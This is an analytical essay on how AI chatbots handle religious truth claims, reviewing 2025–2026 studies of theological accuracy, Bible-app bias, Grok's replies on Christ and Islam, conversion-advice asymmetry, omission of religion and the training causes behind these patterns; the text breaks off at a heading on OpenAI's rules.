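Chinese models no longer outperform American ones on theology, and their lead was never large. In 2025, DeepSeek and the American company Perplexity had the same rounded score, and Gemini was three points behind. The DeepSeek entry was a small model that combined DeepSeek's R1 with Qwen3, from the Chinese company Alibaba, so its answers may not have matched those of DeepSeek's own chatbot.

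The new edition also tests ethics. The researchers asked moral questions with and without mentioning Christianity. For example, they asked whether adultery is wrong if the user's spouse fully consents, and then whether it is wrong *in Christianity* under the same condition. Across all the platforms, the average score was 2.3 out of 5 without the mention of Christianity and 3.9 with it.

The 2.3 average shows how far the models' default moral views are from the graders', while the much higher 3.9 is the better measure of how accurately the models report Christian ethics. Someone who asks whether consensual adultery is wrong has not asked about Christianity, and a secular answer does not misreport what any church teaches. Graham and Noble agree, and write that they don't expect Christian answers from a platform unless the user requests them.

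Some of the remaining 1.1-point gap from a perfect score may be real error, and some may come from disagreement among Christians. Graham and Noble report that American models depart furthest from Christian teaching on sexual ethics, where many liberal Protestants also disagree with evangelical teaching. A model that accurately described both positions could lose points.

A rise from 2.3 to 3.9 shows that a few words in the prompt can change a model's response considerably, but this result concerns conduct rather than doctrine. Repeating the experiment with the resurrection would be easy but not very revealing, because the wording of "In Christianity, did Jesus rise from the dead?" almost gives away the answer. A harder test would be "In Christianity, can a Buddhist be saved without Christ?" The model would have to report an exclusive claim, and Christians' disagreement about its scope, to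 a user who might dislike both.

### Bible chatbots that gave one interpretation

Chatbots can also err in the opposite direction. In January 2026 the Bible Society, a British charity, published *AI, Bible Apps and Theological Bias* (Kurlberg, Schwáb and colleagues), a pilot study of how Bible apps answer questions on which Christians disagree. Christian Today's *Concerns raised over theological bias in AI Bible chatbots* lists the products as Bible GPT, Cross Talk, Biblia Chat, Bible Chat and ChatGPT, which was either a comparison or a fifth subject.

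The researchers asked six questions, including what the best ways to interpret the Bible are and what it says about equality between men and women. Rees Green reports in *Chatbots have 'evangelical' bias, says Bible Society* that they also asked what Exodus 3–4 means "in my context". In those chapters, God speaks to Moses from a burning bush and sends him to free the Israelites from Egypt. The researchers disguised their location so that the apps would treat them as users in different countries. According to the Church Times, they graded the answers on criteria such as attention to the author's intent and application to daily life.

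The chatbots' answers were often clear and kind, but they leaned toward conservative evangelical interpretations, mostly American ones. The researchers found that the chatbots regularly presented one approach as definitive and paid little attention to historical or sacramental readings. A Catholic might expect to hear how the Church has read a passage over the centuries, and a Latin American liberation theologian would want to know what the burning bush has to do with poverty. According to Christian Today, Jonas Kurlberg, one of the researchers, thinks the imbalance matters more because users tend to assume AI answers are neutral.

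These chatbots failed to attribute interpretations, writing "this passage means..." instead of "many evangelicals read this passage as...". They did not relativize Christianity, so a Muslim reader would not be misled about whether Christians think their religion is true. But the reader might get the wrong idea of what most Christians believe, since about half of the world's Christians are Catholic.

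The two projects could grade the same answer in opposite ways. The Gospel Coalition's scholars might give 85 to a confident evangelical explanation of the gospel that Kurlberg and colleagues would count as evidence of bias. An answer that surveyed Catholic, Orthodox and Protestant views would satisfy Kurlberg and colleagues but might score below 80 with the Gospel Coalition's scholars. These grades don't really conflict, because the scholars judge whether an answer is soundly Christian, while Kurlberg and colleagues judge whether it represents the variety of Christians.

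The same chatbot could have both faults. It could give Islam and Christianity equal space when a user asks who Jesus is, then explain a verse of Exodus using only American evangelical interpretations. Six questions to a handful of apps are too few to show how common this is.

### Grok and the false gods

On October 1, 2026, a user of the social network X gave xAI's chatbot Grok a picture and asked it to remove the false gods. The Catholic Herald's *Grok AI affirms the divinity of Christ* (2026) describes the picture as a scene with Thor from the Marvel films, Kratos from the *God of War* video games, Egyptian and Aztec deities, Satan, and the founders of other world religions. Grok returned a picture of Jesus alone. The original picture drew 14 million views.

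Other users then questioned Grok about what it had done, and The Christian Post's *Grok AI chatbot affirms divinity of Christ, citing historical record* (2026) collected the replies. When one user claimed there was no evidence that Jesus had existed, Grok cited Paul, the Jewish historian Josephus and the Roman historian Tacitus, and wrote that virtually all historians accept that he existed. This answer was better than the one Llama gave in 2025.

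Grok then went well beyond historical claims and affirmed Christian doctrine. A user asked whether it confessed that Jesus is the Son of God and believed that God had raised him from the dead. The question closely follows Paul's conditions for salvation in Romans 10:9. Grok answered yes, citing the Bible and "historical evidence for the empty tomb and post-resurrection appearances". In another reply, it ranked Jesus above the Buddha.

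Grok treated Islam differently from Christianity. Muslims believe that God carried Muhammad by night from Mecca to Jerusalem, in many accounts on a winged animal. According to Christianity Daily's *Grok AI Affirms Jesus as “Son of God”*, Grok answered no when asked whether it affirmed this, saying that the story rests on Islamic texts "without independent historical corroboration".

Grok did not apply that standard to the resurrection. It had cited Josephus and Tacitus as evidence that Jesus lived and that Pilate executed him, but neither supports an empty tomb. The accounts of the tomb and the appearances come from Christian texts. A historian could reasonably doubt both miracles for lack of independent evidence, and a believer could accept either by trusting the relevant scripture. Accepting one and rejecting the other on historical grounds needs an argument, which Grok did not give. Grok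 also described the other figures in the picture as purely mythological, although some had founded religions.

Grok described Muslim belief about the Night Journey accurately enough, then denied that the journey happened. A Muslim might be offended, but would have no reason to complain that Grok had treated Islam as a lifestyle rather than as a set of truth claims. Many Christians were delighted that a chatbot had for once treated the resurrection as something that either happened or didn't. The episode shows that a model can treat religious claims as factual claims and still judge them unfairly.

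Grok also wrote that it had "no personal faith, soul, or capacity for religious commitment", and that affirming the evidence for the resurrection did not make it a Christian. This is hard to interpret, because a person who sincerely affirmed that Jesus is the Son of God and rose from the dead would be close to being a Christian.

A year earlier, the Gospel Coalition's graders had found that Grok 4 typically hedged and often included skeptics' views. The reversal may have come from a newer model, different instructions, or the thread itself, where a request to remove "false gods" had already implied that some gods are false. A few public replies are also much weaker evidence than a systematic test, because people share the startling ones, and they don't show how Grok would answer if asked the same question repeatedly in private.

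Two days after the first post, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on X that he was "very uncomfortable" with people attributing religious force to AI models. He did not mention Grok (The Christian Post, *Sam Altman warns against AI gaining religious authority*, 2026). Some readers thought he was responding to a newspaper report about Anthropic's meetings with religious leaders.

### Evidence beyond Christianity

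Nearly all of this evidence concerns Christianity. It is hard to find comparable tests of Islamic, Jewish or Hindu claims, such as that Muhammad was the final prophet, that God gave the Torah to Moses, or that Krishna is the supreme God. The gap matters most for Islam, which ChatGPT's users ask about more than any other religion.

The most useful material so far is ZeMKI's *Multi-model Interreligious Roleplay Archive* (2026), a dataset of 960 answers from 2025 that Kerstin Radde-Antweiler of the University of Bremen helped create. The researchers gave four models a religious question and told them to answer as one of twelve people, six Christian and six Muslim. They used both the ordinary web page and the API, the connection that software developers use, and collected ten answers for each combination of person, model and channel (12 × 4 × 2 × 10 = 960).

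The archive is raw data, with no announced findings about exclusive claims. But researchers could use it to check whether a model playing a Muslim scholar states that Islam is true for everyone or qualifies the claim with "for us Muslims". The 480 Muslim answers could show whether models soften Islam's claims more than Christianity's. Comparing the two channels could show whether the instructions that companies add to their own websites change the answers.

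Both uses have limits. According to the catalogue entry for the *Multi-model Interreligious Roleplay Archive*, the researchers did not choose the Christian and Muslim characters as matching pairs, so softer Muslim answers might only reflect softer characters. Also, a model playing a believer has instructions to sound committed. It would be strong evidence of a habit if the model relativized anyway, but we would learn little from a committed answer about how it responds to a user who simply asks whether Muhammad was a prophet.

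Baylor University's *Baylor Joins Multi-University Consortium to Launch First Cross-Faith AI Benchmark* (2026) describes a newer project, covering several religions, in which a group of four American universities found gaps in how models deal with faith. Its test of religious representation uses questions about subjects such as grief and marriage, where religion might or might not come up, rather than questions about whether a doctrine is true.

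The Institute for Islamic, Christian, and Jewish Studies (ICJS) has created an Interfaith Benchmark to find out whether models treat some religions worse than others. According to ICJS (2026), the benchmark evaluates accuracy, tone, bias and support for constructive dialogue. These aims can conflict. "Muslims and Christians both honor Jesus" has a friendlier tone than "Muslims hold that Christians are wrong to worship Jesus", but the user learns more from the second sentence about why the two religions disagree.

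## Do models lean toward less exclusive religions or toward secular answers?

A chatbot could describe every religion accurately and still encourage people to join some and avoid others. If it were warmer toward religions that accept other paths, it would push users toward religious pluralism. It could also push them toward a secular outlook by answering questions about grief or marriage as though no religion had anything to offer. In May 2026, the Consortium for Evaluating Faith and Ethics in AI (CEFE-AI), the group of four American universities behind the cross-faith benchmark, released one study of how models advise people about conversion and another of how often models mention religion.

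### Asking a chatbot about changing religion

For *When AI Takes Sides on Questions of Faith*, Israelsen, Carty and colleagues (2026) sent 20 models the same short message with different religions filled in. In it, a user who had belonged to one religion all their life now felt drawn toward another and asked for the model's thoughts. The study covered 14 groups, which were Catholics, evangelical and mainline Protestants, Sunni and Shia Muslims, Hindus, Buddhists, Sikhs, Jews, Bahá'ís, Latter-day Saints, Jehovah's Witnesses, atheists and agnostics. The researchers tested every pairing in both directions, which took 182 messages per model and produced 3,640 replies in total.

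The judge, OpenAI's GPT 5.4, rated each reply from 1 (strongly discourages the move) to 7 (strongly encourages it). Six people from the research group then rated a sample of 28 replies, and the judge was within one point of their average in 88% of comparisons. This is good agreement, though the sample was small and both the people and the judge knew they were looking for bias.

Israelsen and colleagues take no position on whether a chatbot should encourage conversion. A model that urges everyone to be cautious is consistent, and so is one that congratulates everyone. They were looking for models that support joining a religion more than leaving it, or the reverse. For each religion *r*, they averaged the ratings of replies to people who wanted to join it (J) and to people who wanted to leave it (L). A model's asymmetry is the average gap between the two, ignoring plus and minus signs, across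 all R religions:

Asymmetry = (1/R) × Σ |J*r* − L*r*|

Suppose researchers test a model on only three religions, and the judge gives these ratings: 3 for A to B, 6 for B to A, 4 for A to C, 5 for C to A, 5 for B to C, and 3 for C to B.

| Religion | Joining (J) | Leaving (L) | J − L |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (6 + 5) / 2 = 5.5 | (3 + 4) / 2 = 3.5 | +2 |
| B | (3 + 3) / 2 = 3 | (6 + 5) / 2 = 5.5 | −2.5 |
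| C | (4 + 5) / 2 = 4.5 | (5 + 3) / 2 = 4 | +0.5 |

The model's asymmetry is (2 + 2.5 + 0.5) / 3, or about 1.67. A model that gave joining and leaving equal support for every religion would score 0.

The last column always adds up to zero in this design because every reply counts once toward joining one religion and once toward leaving another, so the scores are relative. Religion C comes out slightly favored only because the model's replies disfavor B. When the choice is between A and C, the replies favor A.

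Most of the researchers work at Brigham Young University, which belongs to the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints. According to Sinai and Synapses, a project on religion and science, the idea for the consortium came from that church. Latter-day Saints are also one of the 14 groups in the test, and ranked among neither the three most favored nor the three least favored.

### Which religions the models favored

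On average, the 20 models favored Catholicism, the Bahá'í Faith and Sikhism most, supporting joining them more than leaving them. They favored Jehovah's Witnesses, atheism and agnosticism least. Every model showed some asymmetry between joining and leaving, but the direction was the same across all 20 for only two groups, with every model favoring Catholicism and disfavoring Jehovah's Witnesses.

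For nine of the 14 groups, no large majority of models either favored or disfavored the group. Buddhism's average score is close to neutral because Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 strongly favored it while Grok 4.20, GPT 5.4 and two Chinese models strongly disfavored it. The average is therefore little help in predicting how a particular chatbot will respond to a Buddhist.

The three groups at the bottom are there for different reasons. Models tended to support leaving Jehovah's Witnesses but not joining them. For atheism and agnosticism, they tended to support moves in either direction, but supported leaving more than joining. Compared with Catholicism, the odds that a model encouraged joining were 67% lower for Jehovah's Witnesses but only 17% lower for atheism. The odds that it encouraged leaving were 58% higher for Jehovah's Witnesses and 103% higher for atheism.

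Christianity Daily's *Study Finds AI Models Most Favor Agnosticism* (2026) seems to contradict the researchers, who put agnosticism near the bottom. The journalist may have looked only at support for joining, which could make agnosticism's standing seem much better than it would if support for leaving were also considered.

Grok 4.20 was the most asymmetric model by a wide margin. When a lifelong Catholic felt drawn to Buddhism, it replied that this was a serious step, pointed out that Catholics have their own contemplative traditions, and warned against "spiritual tourism". The judge gave this reply a 2. When a lifelong Buddhist felt drawn to Catholicism, Grok called the user brave and suggested that the attraction "may be what Christians call grace", and the judge gave that reply a 7. The phrase "what Christians call" attributes the idea to Christians, but in context the reply still reads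 as encouraging the user toward Catholicism.

Anthropic's Claude models tended to discourage conversion in general, while the other companies' models tended to encourage it. Baylor University reports that models from Anthropic and Meta showed the least bias.

### Do models penalize exclusive religions?

Models may seem to favor tolerant religions over exclusive ones. Jehovah's Witnesses, who regard other churches as part of false religion, were the least favored group. Two of the three most favored groups, Bahá'ís and Sikhs, have a reputation for openness. Bahá'ís believe that God revealed several of the older religions, and the Sikh scripture includes poems by Hindu and Muslim writers.

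Some of the models' wording also supports this reading. Claude Sonnet 4.6 told an agnostic drawn to Jehovah's Witnesses that moving from uncertainty to "this specific denomination is correct" was a significant leap. Gemini 3.1 Pro told a Bahá'í considering becoming a Witness to reflect on whether the Witnesses' "exclusive, Bible-centric approach aligns with your spiritual needs". In a reply the judge scored 7, Gemini recommended mainline Protestantism to an agnostic partly because it emphasizes "inclusivity over rigid dogma".

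But the overall results don't fit a preference for less exclusive religions. All 20 models favored the Catholic Church, which still teaches, in *Dominus Iesus*, that followers of other religions are in a gravely deficient situation. Islam came out close to neutral, although most Muslim scholars have read Qur'an 3:85 as ruling out every other religion since Muhammad. Agnosticism finished in the bottom three, even though agnostics make the least exclusive claim on the list, since they don't claim to know which religion is true. Grok leaned toward the more exclusive religions, favoring Catholics and Protestants over Hindus and Bahá'ís.

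The theory would still have to account for Islam and Grok even if a defender argued that models associate Catholicism with the inclusivism of the Second Vatican Council, and that agnosticism isn't a religion. This defense would also make the theory hard to test, because almost any religion has both a strict and a generous side that a model could pick up.

The Witnesses' low score also has other possible explanations. The replies that discouraged joining them mostly warned about failed predictions that the world would end (in 1914, 1925 and 1975), refusal of blood transfusions, and the shunning of former members. A person can worry about shunning without objecting to the idea that one religion is true. In another of the researchers' examples, GPT 5.4 answered a Protestant drawn to Jehovah's Witnesses and a Protestant drawn to Orthodox Christianity. The Orthodox Church also teaches that it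 is the one true Church, but the judge gave the Orthodox reply a 5 and the Witness reply a 2. GPT 5.4 advised the user to become Orthodox only if persuaded "that it is true", so it treated the decision as partly a question of fact. This is only one pair of replies, but it is consistent with the models reacting to the Witnesses' practices or reputation rather than to their claim to be right.

Israelsen and colleagues chose the 14 groups partly to cover a range from exclusive to pluralist, but they did not rate each group's exclusivity or test whether it predicted the scores. That would be hard to test with only 14 groups, because they also differ in size, reputation, the demands they make on members and how readily they accept converts. A cleaner experiment would give the model two descriptions of an invented religion that differ only in whether the religion teaches that all others are false.

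The researchers also don't call every asymmetry a bias. A model that tells a would-be convert to Judaism to slow down may be describing how rabbis usually respond. A clearly biased adviser can still describe a religion correctly. A chatbot that accurately reports what Jehovah's Witnesses believe about other churches, then advises against joining, has not misstated their religion, though a Witness could reasonably object to the advice.

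### "A harmonious spiritual evolution"

Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a partly inaccurate answer to a lifelong Hindu who felt drawn to the Bahá'í Faith. It called the move "a harmonious spiritual evolution, not a rejection of your past" and said that Bahá'í teachings "beautifully expand upon the spiritual truths you already know".

This is close to the Bahá'í view, which counts Krishna among the messengers who came before Bahá'u'lláh. But Gemini presented that view as fact, and many Hindus would reject it. Hindus who worship Krishna as the supreme God do not see him as one messenger in a series. Most Hindus also believe that people are reborn in this world after death, and Bahá'ís do not. Gemini's phrase "not a rejection of your past" is misleading because a convert would have to give up that belief or reinterpret it.

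The six people gave the reply an average of 5.7, and the judge gave it a 7. The people and the judge disagreed mainly about Gemini's replies. Israelsen and colleagues explain that people found talk of combining religions encouraging, because the user gains new beliefs, while the judge tended to find it discouraging, because the user keeps the old ones. But on average, the judge rated Gemini's replies 0.8 points more encouraging than people did, which is the opposite of what this explanation would predict.

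The explanation fits some of DeepSeek's replies better. DeepSeek told a Latter-day Saint drawn to Buddhism that they could learn from it while keeping their Latter-day Saint commitments. People rated this reply 3.5 on average, near the middle of the scale, and the judge rated it 2. Gemini and DeepSeek both blended two religions, but Gemini presented the blend as a reason to convert and DeepSeek as a reason to stay. A judge asked only about encouragement could reasonably score them at opposite ends of the scale.

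Neither score shows whether a reply is accurate, because the scale measures only encouragement. A developer could make a model more welcoming by having it play down contradictions. Several of the discouraging replies were the most accurate about doctrine. Claude Sonnet 4.6 told a Catholic drawn to Buddhism that the two religions have "genuinely incompatible core beliefs", including whether there is a permanent soul. Grok told a Catholic in a similar position that the religions are "different mountains", not different paths up the same one.

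However, a reply can be warm and encouraging without blurring the differences. GPT 5.4 suggested that a Hindu drawn to Catholicism read a Gospel, attend Mass a few times, and ask "What is true?" as well as what resonates. This shows the user that Catholicism makes claims that might be true or false. People rated the reply 5.3.

*How much of a pluralist is ChatGPT?* (2026), a study from the University of Haifa, ran a survey about conflicts of values, such as the dispute over capital punishment, 120 times on four older chatbots and compared the results with answers from 335 people. The chatbots scored well above the people on "both/and reasoning", which means finding something right in each of two opposing positions. They accepted continuing disagreement only about as much as people did, and less on some moral issues. Gemini 1.5 Pro was the most pluralistic of the four and ChatGPT 4o the least.

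The Haifa researchers use "pluralism" to mean recognizing and valuing different perspectives, which is closer to social pluralism than to Hick's theory. Both/and reasoning is often sensible when values conflict, because a society can give some weight to each. It doesn't work for the question of whether people are reborn after death. The survey did not cover religious doctrine, so it cannot show that these chatbots would have reasoned the same way about rebirth. Gemini's later reply to the Hindu is an example of what both/and reasoning about doctrine would look like.

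### How often do models mention religion?

The other CEFE-AI study, *Omissive Bias in Religious Representation* (Wingate, Carty and colleagues, 2026), asked 27 models 150 questions that don't mention religion, such as how to practice forgiveness, how to recover from heartbreak and what happens after we die. A model judge checked whether each reply mentioned any religion, religious practice or religious leader. On average, 8.4% of replies did.

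The researchers surveyed 1,125 American adults, who each rated ten questions on whether they expected an answer to refer to religion. Axios reports that people expected religion in answers about grief and loss 59% of the time, while models mentioned it 16% of the time. The figures were 55% and 10% for family, parenting and forgiveness, and 45% and 5% for ethics.

The gap is large partly because of how the researchers chose their questions. They started with 343 and kept the 150 on which people's expectations and the models' behavior differed most. This is a reasonable way to make a difficult test, but a poor way to estimate how often models generally leave religion out. Most of the questions came from real conversations with ChatGPT, but before people rated them, the researchers used other models to select questions for which a strong answer would probably be incomplete without religion or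 spirituality. Another 26 of the final 150 came from Latter-day Saint materials.

The survey also asked people to imagine the questions coming up "in conversation between two ordinary people". Someone might expect a friend to mention prayer but not expect or want a chatbot to do so.

When asked "How old is the universe?", GPT-5.4 answered that it is about 13.8 billion years old and explained how scientists know. Wingate and colleagues present this as an example of omission because the reply does not discuss creation narratives or the views of young-earth creationists. Many of the people they surveyed expected religion to come up. But the reply was sufficient if the user only wanted the age of the universe, and listing religious views beside it could make a measurement look like one opinion among several, which Wikipedia's neutrality policy forbids.

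Even a brief mention of religion can earn a reply full marks. Slides published by CEFE-AI (2026) include a reply about happiness that got full marks for referring to Buddhism. The reply says that Buddhism, Stoicism and other contemplative traditions value a calm contentment, but it doesn't say that Buddhists consider craving the cause of suffering or that they teach a path to end it. The judge also missed some mentions. GPT-5.4 told a user who regretted past mistakes that talking to a "spiritual advisor" might help, and the researchers list this reply as containing no religion.

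Wingate and colleagues also conclude that models treat religion as a topic for philosophy, mentioning it for abstract questions about death or truth but rarely for practical troubles such as grief. However, their paper is inconsistent about grief. The results section lists it among the topics on which models mentioned religion most, which agrees with the figures in Axios, but the discussion section lists it among the topics with the lowest scores. Until they clear this up, the finding that models mention religion less than people expect is better supported than any claim about which topics lead models to mention it.

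Models that mention religion more often do not necessarily treat religions more fairly. Deseret News' *Studies find religious bias in AI models* (2026) reports that Grok 4.20 was one of the two best models at mentioning religion but the worst at treating conversions evenly. A company could raise its chatbot's score for mentioning religion by having it recommend a Catholic priest to everyone, which would favor one religion over the others.

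The omission study provides little evidence about how chatbots present exclusive claims, because a reply about heartbreak that never mentions Islam cannot misstate it. Still, someone who brings every serious problem to a chatbot and gets only psychological advice may come to think religion is irrelevant to them. The sociologist Christopher Helland, interviewed about the two studies in *Is AI really neutral about religion?* (Brown, 2026), thinks that chatbots gain influence over beliefs as people use them repeatedly and come to trust them. That is plausible, but neither study followed users over time.

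Wingate and colleagues suggest that a model could include religion in its advice by mentioning prayer or clergy as one possible source of help, or by asking whether the user would like a religious perspective. They don't recommend that it cover several religions at once. If a chatbot added a sentence each on Christianity, Islam, Judaism, Hinduism and Buddhism to its advice on heartbreak, it would be giving an all-sides answer that nobody had requested.

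### Gloo and "procedural secularism"

Researchers at Gloo, an American company that sells AI products and other technology to churches and Christian organizations, argue that models have a secular worldview of their own. In *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence Through a Christian Understanding of Human Flourishing*, Skytland, Parsons and colleagues (2026) call it "Procedural Secularism", which they define as a pattern in which a model avoids explicit theological commitments, prioritizes individual autonomy and subjective well-being, and uses moral language drawn from therapy or general consensus.

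They tested 20 models on 807 questions about seven areas of life. Somewhat more than half of the questions were open-ended, and the rest had correct answers. Model judges scored the replies under a general rubric for human flourishing and again under a Christian one, which rewards grounding in the Bible and coherence with Christian theology. The average overall score was 78 under the general rubric and 61 under the Christian one, a fall of 17 points. The size of the fall varied by area:

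| Area | Points lost | Score under general rubric | Score under Christian rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faith | 31 | 79 | 48 |
| Happiness | 21 | 82 | 61 |
| Meaning | 19 | 74 | 55 |
| Finances | 16 | 83 | 67 |
| Relationships | 11 | 84 | 73 |
| Character | 10 | 66 | 56 |
| Health | 5 | 80 | 75 |

Every model's overall score fell by 10 to 22 points. A small fall isn't necessarily a good sign, since the model whose score fell least, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, also had the lowest score under both rubrics.

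Skytland and colleagues illustrate the difference with a user who is struggling to forgive a close friend. A typical model's reply calls forgiveness "a powerful tool for your own healing" and suggests journaling and therapy. This reply scores lower on the Christian rubric than one that quotes Ephesians 4:32 on forgiving others as God has forgiven us, and recommends prayer and perhaps talking to a pastor.

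The user didn't mention Christianity, and the typical reply makes no claim about it. A rubric that rewards Christian content will give the reply a low score, but that score alone doesn't show that the model misrepresents Christian teaching. The AI Christian Benchmark's question about whether God exists had the same problem. If the user had asked what Christianity teaches about forgiveness, the typical reply would have been an error, because it replaces a duty to God and other people with a benefit to oneself. The published averages don't separate these two situations.

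Skytland and colleagues acknowledge much of this. They write that readers should interpret the scores comparatively, as alignment with a particular set of values, not as measures of correctness. They also report that models can write committed Christian answers when users ask for them.

Their more interesting argument is that a secular answer isn't neutral either. In another example, a user with a successful career feels that nothing matters and asks how to find a deeper purpose. The typical model suggests reflecting on personal values and trying new activities until a purpose emerges. Christians who believe that God has given them a purpose would say this is the wrong place to look, and many Muslims would agree. A model can therefore contradict a religion without mentioning it. But the higher-scoring reply says that purpose "is not self-authored", presenting this as the Christian view. A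 secular humanist would disagree with that view just as strongly, so replacing one reply with the other would change who has reason to object.

Gloo's *Flourishing AI Initiative Insights Report* (2026) updated the results in June with 36 models. Faith again had the largest fall, at 30 points. The overall gap between the two rubrics had narrowed, which could mean that models were getting better at Christian reasoning. Gloo thinks it more likely narrowed because the list of models changed, since by its count only five were available for both tests. But the earlier results also include GPT-5.2, and a change in the list cannot explain why its score under the Christian rubric rose from 66 in December to 78 in June.

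Some of the change in scores may come from the test itself. GPT-5.1's accuracy on the factual questions about character dropped from 83% to 37% between the two general tests, and another model went from zero to scores in the 70s and 80s on several questions about faith. Gloo used the same two OpenAI models as judges both times, but says it can't control how those models change. With swings this large, differences of a few points between companies don't mean much.

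Gloo has a commercial reason to find that general-purpose models serve Christians badly. The company describes its business as "values-aligned AI" on its *Flourishing AI Initiative* page and names churches there among the benchmark's intended users. In December, the only model that scored higher under the Christian rubric than under the general one was a DeepSeek model with Gloo's guardrails added. Gloo has not published the full set of questions and replies, so outsiders cannot read the low-scoring answers and judge what was wrong with them.

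A rubric built on Islam or Buddhism would probably also lower the scores, since a reply that mentions no religion also lacks Muslim or Buddhist content. According to Wadsworth's *AI and Benchmarks* (2026), Wingate said in a July webinar that tests on Buddhism and Hinduism are scarce partly because a test is easier to write for a religion with a clear hierarchy of official doctrine. The religions that state their exclusive claims most formally are therefore likely to get tests first.

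Skytland and colleagues propose a follow-up that would come closer to measuring misrepresentation. They would instruct the models to answer from a Christian perspective and see how far the scores rise. If the 31-point gap on faith mostly disappeared, it would show that the models can give Christian answers but don't do so unless asked. If a large gap remained, it would suggest that the models were getting something wrong about Christianity, or that Gloo counts a narrower range of answers as Christian than the models produce.

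## Why do models answer this way?

Models that can write committed Christian answers on request tend to survey several religions by default. This default could come from the training text, the ratings that people and other models gave the model's answers, company rules, or the way the user asked. These causes overlap because companies use their rules to decide which answers deserve good ratings. Companies publish little about their training, so researchers mostly have to infer the causes from the answers.

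### The text a model learns from

Some of the clearest evidence that training text matters comes from OpenAI's GPT-3, which was trained only to predict text and had no post-training. In 2021 Abid and colleagues had it continue short texts about members of different religions. As Israelsen and colleagues recount, 66% of the continuations about Muslims mentioned violence, compared with 5% to 15% for Jews, Christians, Buddhists and others. The association must have come from what people had written. In 2022 other researchers found that models trained not to give openly biased answers still showed bias when a prompt included common Muslim names, so post-training can apparently hide a bias without removing it.

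Neither study looked at truth claims, but training text could also affect how models present them. Much of the writing that answers "Who is Jesus?" comes from encyclopedias, textbooks and news sites with readers of every religion and none, and a model trained on it will pick up its style. The writing that answers "What is the gospel?" comes mostly from Christians. The Gospel Coalition suggests that this question got the best answers in its 2025 benchmark because the web has plenty of good text about the gospel that fits the Nicene Creed.

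The Gospel Coalition argues that the gaps between platforms' scores must come from the companies' "alignment teams", the staff who shape a model's behavior, because the platforms learned from nearly the same text and run on similar chips. But companies don't publish full lists of their training data, so outsiders can't confirm that the text was nearly the same. Some platforms also search the web before answering. The Gospel Coalition reports that often more than half of Grok's citations came from X, Reddit and Quora, which could give its answers a different tone whatever its alignment team did.

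The Gospel Coalition also suggests that DeepSeek and Perplexity may have scored best because people had interfered less with their religious answers. That explanation fits poorly with how DeepSeek made the tested version. DeepSeek trained a small Qwen model on the output of its larger R1 model, and this training is a form of post-training.

### Why raters might prefer all sides

An answer that presents several views can rank highest overall even if few people like it best. Suppose a company asks raters to rank three replies to "Did Jesus rise from the dead?" One says yes, one says no, and one reports several views.

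| Share of raters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | Yes | Several views | No |
| 40% | No | Several views | Yes |
| 20% | Several views | Yes or no | Yes or no |

Only a fifth of the raters ranked the several-views reply first, but raters as a whole preferred it to "yes" by 60 to 40 and to "no" by the same margin. Post-training on these rankings would push the model toward reporting several views, even though nobody told the raters to be neutral.

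That is a reasonable result for this question. It becomes a problem if models answer the same way when asked "What do Christians believe about the resurrection?", where the raters have nothing to compromise about. The numbers are invented, and companies would have to release their raters' judgments on religious questions to confirm the explanation.

When a model does the rating, the written principles it applies are sometimes public. Anthropic (2023) published a comparison of two lists of such principles, one of which included "Choose the response that most acknowledges more than one correct answer." This principle suits a question about how to cook rice, but on whether Muhammad was the final prophet, it favors a reply implying that yes and no are both correct, which relativizes the claim. A principle that rewarded acknowledging more than one *view* would not have this effect. The list is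 three years old and can't explain what today's models write, but it shows how training on a principle about open-mindedness could lead a model to relativize.

### Why the same sentence keeps coming back

The Gospel Coalition's main evidence for deliberate design is repetition. On several questions, a platform opened most of its answers with the same or nearly the same sentence. The report calls this "mathematically improbable" and concludes that companies intentionally included the sentences.

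A language model gives every possible next word a probability, and these probabilities determine how often it repeats a sentence exactly. If it gave each word of a 20-word sentence a probability of 50%, it would write that exact sentence about once in a million answers (0.5²⁰). At 97% per word, it would write the sentence in about 54% of its answers (0.97²⁰ ≈ 0.54). Lowering a setting called temperature also makes repetition more likely, because it favors the most probable words.

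Post-training tends to make models more confident in this way. In a standard version of the method, developers first estimate a reward *r* for each answer from people's choices, then adjust the model to earn more reward without moving too far from its earlier behavior. For two openings, A and B, the ideal result is

new odds of A over B = old odds × e^((*r*A − *r*B)/β)

where a smaller β lets the model move further. Suppose A and B start out equally likely and raters choose A 73% of the time, which corresponds to a reward difference of 1. If β is 1, the model ends up writing A 73% of the time too. If β is 0.25, the odds become e⁴, or about 55 to 1, and the model writes A 98% of the time. A mild preference among raters has become a nearly fixed sentence that no employee wrote.

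Claude, Llama and GPT-4o all called Jesus a "central figure" of Christianity, as does Wikipedia. Shared training text explains this better than three companies separately choosing the same words. Meta also had no obvious reason to deliberately insert Llama's mistaken statement that scholars are still debating whether Jesus existed.

The Gospel Coalition could test its theory by asking the same platforms who Napoleon was. If those answers also open with the same sentence most of the time, the repetition has nothing to do with religion.

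Companies are still responsible for how their models answer, because they choose the raters, write the instructions and decide how much to adjust the model. The Gospel Coalition quotes Sam Altman as saying that one researcher's small tweak can change how ChatGPT talks to everybody. So its report could be right that human decisions shape the answers, even if it is wrong that someone wrote the opening lines.

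### What 36% of the variance means

The conversion study offers more systematic evidence. Israelsen and colleagues calculated how much of the variation in their scores went with each feature of the test:

| Source of variation | Share |
|---|---|
| Which religion the user would join or leave | 30.2% |
| How encouraging the model was in general | 14.8% |
| How differently each model treated particular religions | 21.1% |
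| Everything else | 34.0% |

The second and third rows add up to the 36% that the researchers call model-related. They think pretraining alone is unlikely to produce differences this large, and "therefore suppose" that post-training plays a crucial role.

This is a sensible guess, but the test can't confirm it. The 20 models differed in size and training text as well as post-training, and the 36% includes the effects of all three. The figure also depends on which models the researchers picked. Grok 4.20 was such an outlier that leaving it out would probably have lowered the figure. And 14.8 of the 36 points reflect only whether a model was warm or cautious about conversion in general. A model that told everyone to slow down would add to that share without favoring any religion.

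The first row doesn't distinguish between the causes either. Nearly all the models discouraged joining Jehovah's Witnesses and encouraged leaving, perhaps because they learned from similar text, because their companies post-trained them similarly, or because they responded to facts about the Witnesses, such as shunning.

The study gave the models no guidance in system prompts, so hidden instructions to favor Catholicism probably don't explain the results. To isolate the effect of post-training, researchers would have to train copies of a single pretrained model on different ratings and ask every copy the same questions. An easier first step would be to compare the pretrained and chat versions of a model whose developer has released both.

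### OpenAI's rules

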